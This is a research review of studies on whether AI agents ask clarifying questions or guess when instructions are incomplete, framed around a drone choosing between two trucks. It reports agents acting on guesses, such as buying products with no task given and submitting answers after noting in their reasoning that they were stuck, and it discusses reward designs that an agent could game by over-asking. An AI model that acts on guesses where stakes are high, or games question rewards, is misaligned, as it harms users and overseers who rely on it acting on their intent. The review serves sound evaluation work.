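Ask-F1 treats irrelevant questions and missed gaps as equally bad, which is questionable where mistakes do serious harm. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks eight questions, four of which are relevant and cover all the gaps. Another asks two relevant questions and guesses at the other two gaps. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67 percent, although the second agent could guess wrong twice. Ask-F1 leaves out L, the harm of a wrong strike in the truck example. It also counts a sensible question as irrelevant if the annotators didn't list the gap it refers to.

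### The results in April 2026

When given all the information, the four models in the paper solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks in at least one of three runs (pass@3). When they had to find what was missing and ask for it, they solved 4 to 24 percent.

| Model | SQL: solved with full information | SQL: solved when it had to ask | SQL: gaps asked about | Software: solved with full information | Software: solved when it had to ask | Software: gaps asked about |
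|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |

The collapse in scores exaggerates how poorly the agents asked questions, because an agent that misses a single gap fails the whole task. If an agent has a 60 percent chance of asking about each gap, independently, it will cover all four gaps in a task only 13 percent of the time. Over three runs, its chance of doing so at least once is 34 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 60 percent of the gaps in the SQL tasks, which have four gaps on average, and solved 34 percent of the tasks, so missed gaps alone are enough to explain its low score.

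All four models did worse on the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that the models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill in a missing detail with the usual choice and don't notice it was missing. A term like "quick pit stop" has no usual definition, so it is easier to notice that one is missing.

The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and instead acted on a wrong belief. Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice. In 45 percent of the cases the researchers classed as alignment failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

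### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie measured that second kind of failure in May 2026. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. When the models were simply asked to answer, they asked clarifying questions in at most about 5 percent of their responses. The two Claude models asked most often.

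The figure of 60 to 80 percent overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because several of them also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100 percent of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 instead tended to call questions clear. It was right about roughly 90 percent of the clear questions and 15 to 27 percent of the ambiguous ones. The models still had some ability to recognise ambiguity that they didn't use when answering.

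The second figure probably makes the models look worse than it should. The prompt asked for an answer, and a good response to an ambiguous trivia question is often to give both answers and explain the difference. Su and Cardie sorted responses into answers, clarifying questions and refusals, so a response like that counted as an answer. The models, which included GPT-3.5, were also already old when the study appeared.

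When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages with the question, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. This finding may well hold for later models. The passages contained facts that could answer some version of the question, but they couldn't show which version the user meant.

### Acting on "xxxx"

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, found the same effect in agents that act. They took moments from the middle of recorded tasks in three simulated environments: a household, a set of science experiments and an online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the history of earlier actions, the current view and the list of possible actions. They told the agents they could either act or ask a question.

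An agent in this position has no goal, so it has a strong reason to ask. For three of the five models, the table shows the share of responses in which the model acted in the environment instead of asking.

| Model | Household | Science experiments | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

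The agents' behavior depended heavily on whether the situation suggested a next step. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 percent of responses when there was a suggested step, such as when it was holding an object next to an open shelf, and in 28.9 percent when it still had to choose an object or a place. In the shop, a product page with every option already selected suggested clicking "buy", but the agent could not know whether the customer wanted that product, or wanted to buy anything.

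In some responses, the model noted that the task description was missing but went ahead anyway. This is partly defensible, because a person who takes over a half-finished job can often infer the goal from the work already done, and most of these actions were harmless. But Liu and colleagues had checked the recorded histories for anything that gave the goal away, and completing a purchase on such evidence is a poor guess. Similarly, when a drone has flown to the airfield, found a truck and readied its weapon, the situation suggests a next step but doesn't indicate which truck the operator meant.

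### The leaderboard in December 2026

HiL-Bench scores were still low in late May, when *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) put the best result at around 30 percent. The paper also found that the problem persisted in commercial harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. By 22 October, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 79.67 percent, and the next model was at 66.89. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 was at 77.33 percent, Grok 4.7 at 76 and Meta's Muse Ember 1.0 at 74.

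Scale Labs reports both Ask-F1 and pass@3, and the figures in the table appear to be pass@3. Nearly all of them correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (77.33 percent is 232 tasks), which would not be expected of Ask-F1, a harmonic mean. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 4.33 percent in the table also matches its pass@3 in April, not its Ask-F1 of 27 percent.

The commentary on the same page still describes the April results, and its figures for some models differ from those in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 has a pass@3 of 24 percent in the commentary and 38.33 percent in the table. Comparing April's 24 percent with December's 80 percent would therefore exaggerate the progress. Comparing older and newer models within the table is safer.

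| Model family | Older model | Later model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Opus 4.6: 38% | Opus 5.5: 59% | Fable 5.2: 77% |
| OpenAI's GPT | GPT-5.3 Codex: 4% | GPT-5.5: 40% | GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
| Google's Gemini | 3.1 Pro: 35% | 3.8 Flash: 41% | 4 Argon: 62% |
| Kimi | K2.6: 19% | K3: 43% | K3.1 Pro: 61% |

Scores rose by at least 27 points in every row, far more than the margins of error of three to six points. The rise wasn't steady. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest OpenAI model in the "xxxx" study, scored 32 percent, lower than GPT-5.5 before it and about half the score of GPT-6 Astra after it. So results for that model may not hold for its successors.

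Meta has an interest in the outcome because it bought a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale AI in 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and its models hold first, fourth and sixth place. It also advertises this ability. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports the company's claim that the model asks for clarification when requests are ambiguous. However, Muse Wonder's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 is within the margin of error, and the results for those two models don't depend on Meta's stake, so the general rise looks real regardless of which model leads.

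It is harder to judge how far these results extend beyond the benchmark. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, and Elfeki and colleagues had already shown that a model trained with a reward for good questions learns to ask better ones, so developers knew what the test looked like and how to improve on it. Pass@3 also gives each agent three tries, while an agent controlling a drone over two trucks would get only one. A model that solves 77 percent of tasks in at least one of three runs solves between 39 and 77 percent in a single run, depending on how much its runs on the same task vary.

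### What "models rarely ask" still describes

By December 2026, the best models were asking often when told that a person was available and instructed to ask. An agent can't score 77 percent on HiL-Bench without asking several well-aimed questions in most tasks. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the same agent would ask without that instruction, and most people who give an agent a vague order don't invite questions.

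The same models can behave differently from one test to another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves 61 percent of the HiL-Bench tasks, but when its task was just "xxxx", it acted in 73 percent of its responses in the household and 96 percent in the shop, even though the prompt permitted questions. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 solve 38 and 48 percent of the HiL-Bench tasks, but when Ji and colleagues let coding agents stop and ask about unclear server commands, DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7 percent of runs. The tasks differ, so the instruction to ask can't explain all of the difference in results, but a high HiL-Bench score doesn't mean that a model asks whenever it should.

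In the same tests by Ji and colleagues, Anthropic's small Haiku model asked fairly often even without strong encouragement, in 38 to 45 percent of runs depending on the harness. Nearly all of the instructions were unclear by design, so it still failed to ask in more than half of the cases.

*Beyond Correctness* (October 2026), a paper on database queries, found that agents that asked questions tended to stop before they had resolved everything that was unclear. Requiring more questions had diminishing returns. With ten questions per query, an average of 4.8 addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 were about unimportant details, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

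Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested in November whether agents ask about the facts that matter. The 43 tasks involve planning for other people, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, and a simulated operator has facts that are missing from the agent's request and records. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others are worded similarly but don't affect it. Four frontier models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the best plan and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't. The models asked many questions but chose them only slightly better than chance.

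When information was missing, the models' first plans were unworkable in 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had every fact from the start. HiL-Bench had shown the same pattern in April, seven months earlier, in a different kind of work.

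## Why models guess, and what makes them ask

Some researchers think models guess when they could ask a question because of how developers train them. Others blame the benchmarks developers use to compare models, or the context and harness the agent works in. Experiments support the claims about context and the harness. The claims about training and benchmarks are plausible but rest mostly on argument.

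### Explanations for guessing

A language model first learns to continue text. A tool call is also text, and if it has a slot for a date, a date is a more likely continuation than a blank. Wang, Juluan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Ask*, say this kind of training is why agents invent details that users leave out. They studied the errors in real user instructions and built a benchmark from them. Agents do invent details, but the cause is a conjecture, and testing it would take models trained in some other way. It also can't be the whole explanation, because every model on the HiL-Bench leaderboard began with this training, and their scores range from 4 to 80 percent. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a prompt that told agents to ask whenever an unclear instruction held them up did much better than existing methods, so the tendency is at least easy to weaken.

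Later in training, developers usually have people compare possible replies and teach the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this favours guessing. For example, a user who asks about "football" may mean either of two sports. A rater comparing a complete answer with a clarifying question cannot see what the question would have led to, so the answer looks better.

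Zhang and colleagues describe this as speculation, and their experiment tests only part of it. They ranked clarifying questions either with a reward model built from 3.8 million ratings of single replies or by whether each question led to the right answer one turn later. All three language models they tried did better when trained on the second ranking. This is good evidence that ratings of single replies are a poor way to pick out useful questions. But both sets of trained models always asked, so the comparison doesn't show that such ratings make a model answer when it should ask.

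Scale Labs points out in the HiL-Bench paper that the usual coding benchmarks score only the result, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly does as well as one that checked. In the terms of the truck example, L is zero and nobody is there to ask. An agent with three equally likely readings of the instructions expects a third of a point from guessing and nothing from stopping. This incentive follows from the scoring, but it is harder to establish that pursuing such scores has made models guess more, because the instructions in these benchmarks are supposed to be complete and outsiders can't see how developers choose between versions of a model.

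There is better evidence that context can make models less likely to ask. Su and Cardie's models asked for clarification less often when the same questions came with Wikipedia passages. In failed HiL-Bench runs, Scale Labs found that confusing database layouts led agents to settle on the wrong table or column, and that cross-references in large codebases led them to plausible but wrong code. Removing the context wouldn't solve the problem, because agents also need it to notice most of the gaps.

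The possible damage from a wrong guess seems to influence agents' behavior less than it should. Ji and colleagues varied the cues about an action's "blast radius", meaning how much of a system it could affect, and found that the cues only weakly influenced what coding agents did.

### Changing the instructions and the harness

A harness can discourage questions even if it includes a tool for asking them. Trinh and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM 5.1. The first three have their own question tools, but the agents rarely used them. In some cases the harness strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to making changes, which is when most gaps in HiL-Bench tasks become apparent.

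The researchers then wrote detailed guidance on when and how to ask, reinforced it in the system prompt, and gave a second question tool to the three agents that already had one built in. All the agents improved, and those three used the new tool much more effectively than their own. The share of tasks Codex solved in at least one of three runs rose from 7 to 53 percent, while Claude Code's rose from 3 to only 15 percent.

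Codex and Claude Code responded to different wording. Codex reacted strongly to orders. Its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 when the instructions said it would fail unless it asked and forbade it to infer answers from existing code. The same text added only 0.9 questions for Claude Code, which solved 12 percent of tasks. Claude Code had been using a clause that let agents skip a question if the codebase could settle it. Replacing that clause with a ban on inference raised its score by 22 percent. That is a relative gain, equal to at most about three percentage points, because its best score was 15 percent.

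Claude Code and Codex ran different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the harness makes Claude Code harder to persuade. GPT-5.5's scores are a better clue. It scores 40 percent on the Scale Labs leaderboard, where the prompt states that a knowledgeable person is available, but scored 7 percent in Codex with the default settings. The sets of tasks may differ somewhat, but so large a gap is hard to explain unless the harness contributes.

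Instructions this forceful can easily produce needless questions. A ban on inferring answers from the codebase also stops an agent from looking things up, which is often better than interrupting someone. Codex averaged 4.7 questions on HiL-Bench tasks, which have 3.8 gaps on average, so it asked about one unnecessary question per task even if it found every gap. Trinh and colleagues check for needless questions by measuring the share that are relevant. But every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent with these instructions would interrupt a user whose request was clear. Ambig-SWE included complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly all of them under the strongest prompt.

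### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent may not notice that it has misunderstood a task while it is editing code. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, therefore split the work between two agents. One navigates the codebase and makes the changes, while the other follows the record of the first agent's work and looks for signs of missing information. They tested this on software problems with details removed, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness. The two-agent system solved 69.4 percent of the problems, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent that could also ask questions.

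*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post for Codex users, reports further results from the paper's June revision, which added the model Kimi K2.6.

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions possible | 54.8% | – |
| Details missing, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Details missing, second agent looks for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
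| All details supplied | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, the second agent recovered nearly all of the performance lost to the missing details. The system asked questions on 68.8 percent of tasks. To check for over-asking, Edwards and Schuster looked at the remaining tasks, of which the system solved 76.9 percent and an agent that could never ask solved 77.6 percent. These figures imply that questions raised the success rate from about 44 to 66 percent on the tasks where the system did ask. The system therefore chose well when to ask, although a few more questions might have helped on the tasks where it didn't.

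The split alone doesn't prevent over-asking. With Kimi K2.6, the system asked on 87 percent of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with 3.1 for Claude on the tasks where it asked. Both solved the same share of tasks overall, so Kimi's extra questions seem to have helped little.

The second agent still relies on the model's own judgement about whether to ask. *CONTRA* (October 2026), a method for coding agents, first searches broadly for possible questions, then filters out those that aren't needed. With a limit of five questions, it balanced relevance and coverage of gaps better than either direct prompting or the *Ask or Assume?* approach, in agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *CONTRA*, the two older approaches often miss necessary questions, so the good results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 may partly reflect the tasks Edwards and Schuster chose.

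### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general rules for their models' behavior, which cover unclear requests. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to offer a safe guess where they can, state their assumptions, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It added that agents should work within a scope agreed with the user, which includes when to pause for clarification or approval.

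In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. Anthropic treats waiting for a person as a real drawback on long tasks, and wants Claude to look for ways to reduce it, such as asking a question while continuing other work, or making choices that are visible and easy to reverse. It also says that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

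Both companies accept some guessing when a mistake would do little harm. They differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI relies more on an agreement made in advance, and Anthropic more on the model's judgement at the time. Under either approach, an agent should ask which of two trucks to destroy, but under OpenAI's it need not ask if the operator has already authorised it to choose. Neither company sets a number for how sure the model has to be.

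Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will ask. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely asked questions on HiL-Bench in Claude Code's default setup, even though the benchmark's tasks are designed to lack information the model needs.

### Rewarding questions in training

Training a model to ask clarifying questions can make this behavior depend less on the prompt. Deciding how much to reward a question is difficult because its benefit appears only after someone has answered it. Researchers have tried at least four kinds of reward.

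Zhang and colleagues reward a clarifying question according to the answers it leads to one turn later. They took real Google queries that several annotators had answered, and treated each answer as a different user. A simulated user replies to the model's question, the model answers, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. Suppose three of five users mean one kind of football and two mean the other. A direct answer satisfies at most three of them, while a good question can satisfy all five. Ties go to the direct answer, which is meant to prevent needless questions.

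The three trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The method raised the match between their answers and the expected ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points over training on ratings of single replies, but these models asked a question on every query. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so on about 56 percent of queries and lost most of the gain. Its choices agreed with human judgements of which queries were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than the 52.1 percent expected from choosing at random.

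The tie rule may fail because questions also helped when nothing was ambiguous. On clear queries, Llama 2 scored 25 when it answered directly and 38 when it always asked a question. The simulated users knew the expected answer, and their replies could hint at it even though the researchers discarded any that contained it. A model trained on such results learns to ask for help with the answer as well as for clarification.

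Scale Labs rewards the questions themselves, using a version of Ask-F1 broken into smaller rewards that are easier to learn from. The model gains 0.3 for a question that targets a gap and loses 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved point. At the end, it also gains a reward equal to the share of gaps it found. The team trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks, with separate versions for database queries and software repairs, and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. The questions became more relevant and covered more of the gaps. The models also solved a larger share of the tasks, even though the reward didn't depend on solving them.

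This reward is generous to uncertain questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one is worth 0.3 plus a quarter of a point for coverage, or 0.55 in total. A question with probability q of hitting a new gap is then worth asking when

0.55q > 0.1(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above about 15 percent. An agent that follows the reward closely could ask five or six irrelevant questions for every useful one. The higher relevance on new tasks suggests that the trained model didn't go that far, but all its training tasks had gaps, so it never had to learn when to ask nothing. A designer could raise the penalty of 0.1 for a system whose users have little time, or leave it low for one that controls weapons.

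### Information and its use

A third approach rewards a question for what the model learns from the answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compare the probability that a model gives to the user's true goal before and after the exchange:

R = (1/n) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

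G is the true goal written as n tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. If the probability of the right truck rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the difference in brackets is 0.59. Asking "Shall I proceed?" would leave the probability at 0.5, so the reward would be zero, the same as for not asking. A reply can also distract the model and lower the probability of the true goal, which makes the reward negative, so not asking is sometimes the best choice.

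Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a small, separate model (1.7 billion parameters) that decides when to question customers on behalf of a shopping agent. The training data came from 500 simulated retail conversations. The simulated customer gave information only when asked specific, relevant questions, because a more talkative one would have let the model earn rewards with vague questions.

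Across five agents, the trained questioner raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. With the agent built on Qwen3-8B, the questioner stepped in 1.3 times per task after training, down from 4.2. The researchers also tested directly for over-asking by varying the maximum number of questions. Success rose from about 15 percent to more than 21 percent at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that too much dialogue distracts the agent.

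Missing information explained only a small part of these agents' failures. The Qwen3-8B agent solved 15.4 percent of tasks with vague requests, 17.8 percent with the trained questioner, and only 18.0 percent when it had the customer's full request from the start. The questioner achieved nearly all the improvement that clarification could provide, but the agent was too weak to benefit much. The questioner also intervened only after the agent had made a tool call and seen the result, which would be too late if the call fired a weapon.

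An answer can tell the agent something about the user without helping it decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AM-Bench's) gives the example of two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help the agent choose between them, but asking about an arrival deadline does.

Their method, CLEAT, published in October, rewards a question according to how much it improves the outcome. From a given point in a conversation, it runs the rest of the task five times with the same hidden user goal. In two runs the agent carries on as it likes, in two it first gets the answer to a question that looks promising, and in one it first gets the answer to another question. A question's value is the average result after asking it minus the average result when the agent carries on. This resembles the expected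 value of perfect information, but the usual formula assumes the agent makes the best possible use of the answer. CLEAT measures what this particular agent gains, which can be zero if it ignores the answer or negative if it misuses it.

A small additional network, the controller, learns to predict this value during the same runs that train the agent to use answers better. The two have to learn together because a question's value changes as the agent improves. When the researchers froze the controller's predictions early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they checked.

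With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the best alternative and 26.7 percent for the untrained model. On IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask in 84.0 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent without training and 66.7 percent with the researchers' own version of the information-gain reward.

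The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague IN3 instructions. Its accuracy over vague and complete instructions together was lower, at 84.0 percent, so it must have asked needless questions on more than 16 percent of the complete ones. One likely reason is that the controller asks whenever it predicts any gain. The researchers set no penalty for asking unless the benchmark specified one, so the user's time counted only where the number of turns was limited.

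The agent also didn't always get every missing detail by asking. On another benchmark, it correctly answered 48.4 percent of the problems with missing information but obtained every missing detail in only 34.9 percent. It therefore guessed or inferred what it hadn't asked about in at least some of the problems it answered correctly.

### Whether the habit carries over

Scale Labs tested whether a model trained to ask questions in one kind of task also asks better questions in another. It trained one version of its model only on database queries and another only on software repairs, then tried each on the other kind of task. Both versions asked better questions in the unfamiliar kind of task, though they improved less than in the kind they had trained on. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone.

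The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The two kinds of task differ in content, but they use the same question tool and harness, and every task has three to five planted gaps. A model could do better on both by learning that HiL-Bench tasks always have something missing. The higher relevance of its questions is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but a better test would also include tasks with no gaps. The experiment also used only one model and 30 test tasks in each area.

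Deng and colleagues found signs of transfer from shopping to airline bookings. Their five agents gained an average of 5.4 points on airline tasks and 1.4 on retail tasks. With only 50 airline tasks, 5.4 points is fewer than three extra successes per agent. Transfer seems to depend on what the training rewards. When the researchers used another model's ratings of question quality as the reward, the result on retail tasks was just as good, but success on airline tasks fell from 14.3 percent with no questions to 8.0 percent.

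Huang and colleagues kept two conversational tasks out of training, and CLEAT improved on both. In one, the agent has to find out details of what a user wants, and the other is a form of twenty questions. Both tasks consist mostly of asking questions, so they test whether an agent asks good questions more than whether it knows when to interrupt a job to ask.

All these tests used text and simulated users, so they don't show whether a model trained on database queries would ask which of two trucks in a video image an operator meant. We also can't assume that it would ask more readily because a strike is irreversible, since coding agents responded little to signs that an action could do widespread damage.

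## When in a task a question helps, and how far the answer can be trusted

An answer that would have prevented a mistake at the start of a task may be useless by the end. If an agent learns halfway through a report that "quarterly" meant fiscal quarters, it has to rebuild the tables it has already made. In a May 2026 paper, Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly answers lose their value by taking 84 tasks with missing details and supplying those details after about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the agent's actions.

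The agents in this experiment couldn't ask questions. Instead, the user sent them a message partway through, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." This separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at noticing that it needs one. The researchers also ran the tasks with complete instructions and without ever supplying the missing details. Each model had three attempts per condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. A task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

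The tasks came from the LHAW collection: 36 short tool-use tasks, 30 office tasks in a simulated company and 18 software repairs. The missing detail could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. The table shows the share of tasks solved in the most informative cases.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete instructions |
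|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, tool use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, coding | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, coding | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, coding | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal at 10 percent was almost as good as having it from the start, but by 70 percent learning it made no difference. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, meaning a CSV file. Agents that learned this at 10 percent used the right format. At 50 percent, two of three models had to discard several actions, and at 90 percent all three had already finished in the wrong format.

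Missing inputs lost their value more slowly, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that they are worth supplying until about halfway through the task. The evidence for that cut-off is weak. The tool-use figures for inputs cover only 28 combinations of task and model. Agents solved ten of these (36 percent) when the input came at the halfway point, and the rate without any answer would give about nine. In the researchers' own significance tests, answers had a clear benefit only for goals and constraints that the agent couldn't succeed without, and only up to the 30 percent mark. The office tasks add little evidence, because agents solved at most 29 percent of them even with complete instructions.

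### Why some answers go stale sooner

Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of commitment. For a given kind of missing detail,

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

where V(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and C(t) is the agent's commitment, a number from 0 to 1. If commitment has reached 0.5, the answer can be worth at most half of what it was worth at the start.

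An agent's commitment to a goal should rise quickly, because the goal shapes nearly every later step. Its commitment to an input should rise more steadily, since only some steps use the data and the agent may find the right source by exploring. The agent may not discover a constraint until it has broken it, and fixing the violation may then cause new problems. For example, an agent that learned halfway through a budget report that the figures should be in thousands sometimes introduced rounding errors when it converted them.

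Gulati and colleagues define C, the agent's commitment, as the fraction of its actions so far that depended on the missing detail. By this definition, if the missing detail is the goal and the agent's first action depended on it, C would be 1 after that action. The formula would then give the answer no value, even with the rest of the task still to do. The formula makes more sense if C is the share of the whole task that the agent has already done in a way that depends on the detail.

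The model also assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, which is often false for software and true for weapons. A drone flies the same route to the airfield whichever truck the operator wants. Its commitment to one truck stays near zero during the flight and jumps to 1 when it releases the weapon, so asking "Which truck?" keeps almost all its value until then. If the operator hasn't made clear whether to photograph the truck or destroy it, the crew may need the answer before take-off to decide what to load.

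An agent can't always ask early, either. The drone can't ask about two trucks before its camera has found them, and on HiL-Bench an agent's questions covered far more of the gaps once it could see the database. Gulati and colleagues supplied the answers themselves, so their results don't measure this advantage of waiting.

### Whether a late answer does harm

Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint of a task leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Their coding results contradict this. Agents that learned of a constraint 90 percent of the way through solved 68 percent of tasks, compared with 56 percent for agents that never learned of it. Learning of goals or inputs late also helped in coding. Gulati and colleagues are more careful in the main text, where they acknowledge that late constraints did not push results below the baseline.

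The coding figures probably make late answers look somewhat more useful than they are. Some of the repairs took the model only one action, so all five delivery times fell on that action and the "90 percent" answer came no later than the others. The strongest evidence that late answers can do harm comes from tool-use tasks with missing inputs, where success was 25 percent when the answer came at the end and 33 percent without an answer. That is a difference of about two combinations in 28, which is too small to support a rule.

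Late answers waste work. In the office tasks, the share of actions taken before the answer that didn't appear in runs with complete instructions rose from zero when the answer came at the 10 percent mark to 22 percent when it came at the 90 percent mark. Gulati and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on waste, because an agent can learn something useful from exploration that a fully informed agent would have skipped.

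### When the models asked

In a separate set of 300 sessions on office tasks, the models could choose when to ask. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through, and Claude asked its first halfway through.

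Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, which is odd because every task was missing a detail, although the agent could do without some of these details. They also conclude that the models asked about goals too late. That conclusion relies mostly on results from tool-use tasks, but the sessions they were judging used office tasks, where it made no reliable difference when the agent learned the goal.

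Claude succeeded in 11 percent of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent. The researchers suggest that Claude may have asked better questions, but the simulated user gave the missing information whatever the model asked, so a better question couldn't have gotten a better answer. All these models date from 2025, so the asking rates describe an earlier generation. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra do far better on HiL-Bench.

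### Whether the person can answer

Real people are less reliable than a simulated user who always knows the missing detail. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users answered a system's questions correctly 73.1 percent of the time, said they weren't sure 9.6 percent, and answered wrongly 17.3 percent. Nearly one in five definite answers was therefore wrong. The truck example with high stakes and no other evidence needed an operator who was right more than 99 percent of the time.

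The wrong answers were also hard to spot, because people took about seven seconds on average whether they were right or wrong. They took eleven when they weren't sure, so a slow reply was a sign of doubt. Some questions got wrong answers almost every time, possibly because they were ambiguous. A designer could find and remove such questions by testing them on people first.

Sometimes the person being asked doesn't have the information. In *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (Gervits, Roque and colleagues, 2021), 22 people played a robot putting away unfamiliar tools on a spacecraft. They could question a remote "commander", played by an experimenter. Among the ten players who received scripted instructions, those who asked more about locations tended to do worse. "Where is X?" was usually a wasted question, because the commander didn't know where the tools were. But the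 group was small, and the link could also mean that players who were already struggling asked more.

An operator who passes on someone else's order is in a similar position. The drone can ask which of two trucks to destroy, but the operator may have been told only "the truck" by a commander who is now out of reach. If the operator guesses, the drone receives an answer that looks no different from one based on knowledge.

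*Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on software agents, describes a tension between asking what the user can answer and asking what would help the agent. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the answer may not help. A question about the internal state of a cache manager might address the fact the agent needs, but the user has no way of knowing it. A drone operator can probably say whether the target has a canvas cover, but not which of the vision model's labels is right.

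### What the US Army's robot dialogues show

A robot and its operator often see different things. Lukin, Bonial and colleagues (2024) released *SCOUT*, a collection of 278 dialogues of about 20 minutes each, recorded by the US Army Research Laboratory and its partners. In each dialogue, a volunteer called the Commander gave spoken orders to a distant robot as it explored a building and looked for things such as doorways, shovels and shoes. The Commander had a simple map, text messages from the robot, and still photos on request, but no live video.

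One Commander told the robot to go through "the doorway". The robot replied that there was more than one doorway and asked, "The one to my left?" About two seconds later, the Commander began to answer, "the doorway to your left". The quick exchange let the robot continue its task. But the answer repeats the robot's suggestion almost word for word, so we can't tell whether the Commander had meant that doorway from the start or hadn't known there were two and accepted the one the robot suggested.

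In another dialogue, the robot's message mentioned a doorway ahead on the right "and a doorway", then broke off before giving the second one's location. The Commander still replied, "the one closest to you". People will apparently choose between options even without a full description of them.

Bonial, Lukin and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground*, analyse a case where offering a choice of options would have been the wrong response. A Commander ordered the robot down a hallway "underneath the overhead light". The light was in the last photo, but the robot had since moved and the light was no longer in view. After 45 seconds, the Commander was told that no overhead light was visible and was offered a new photo. After seeing it, the Commander instead ordered the robot to move to the right of a red bucket. The new photo corrected the Commander's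 outdated understanding of the scene, which a question about the overhead light could not have done.

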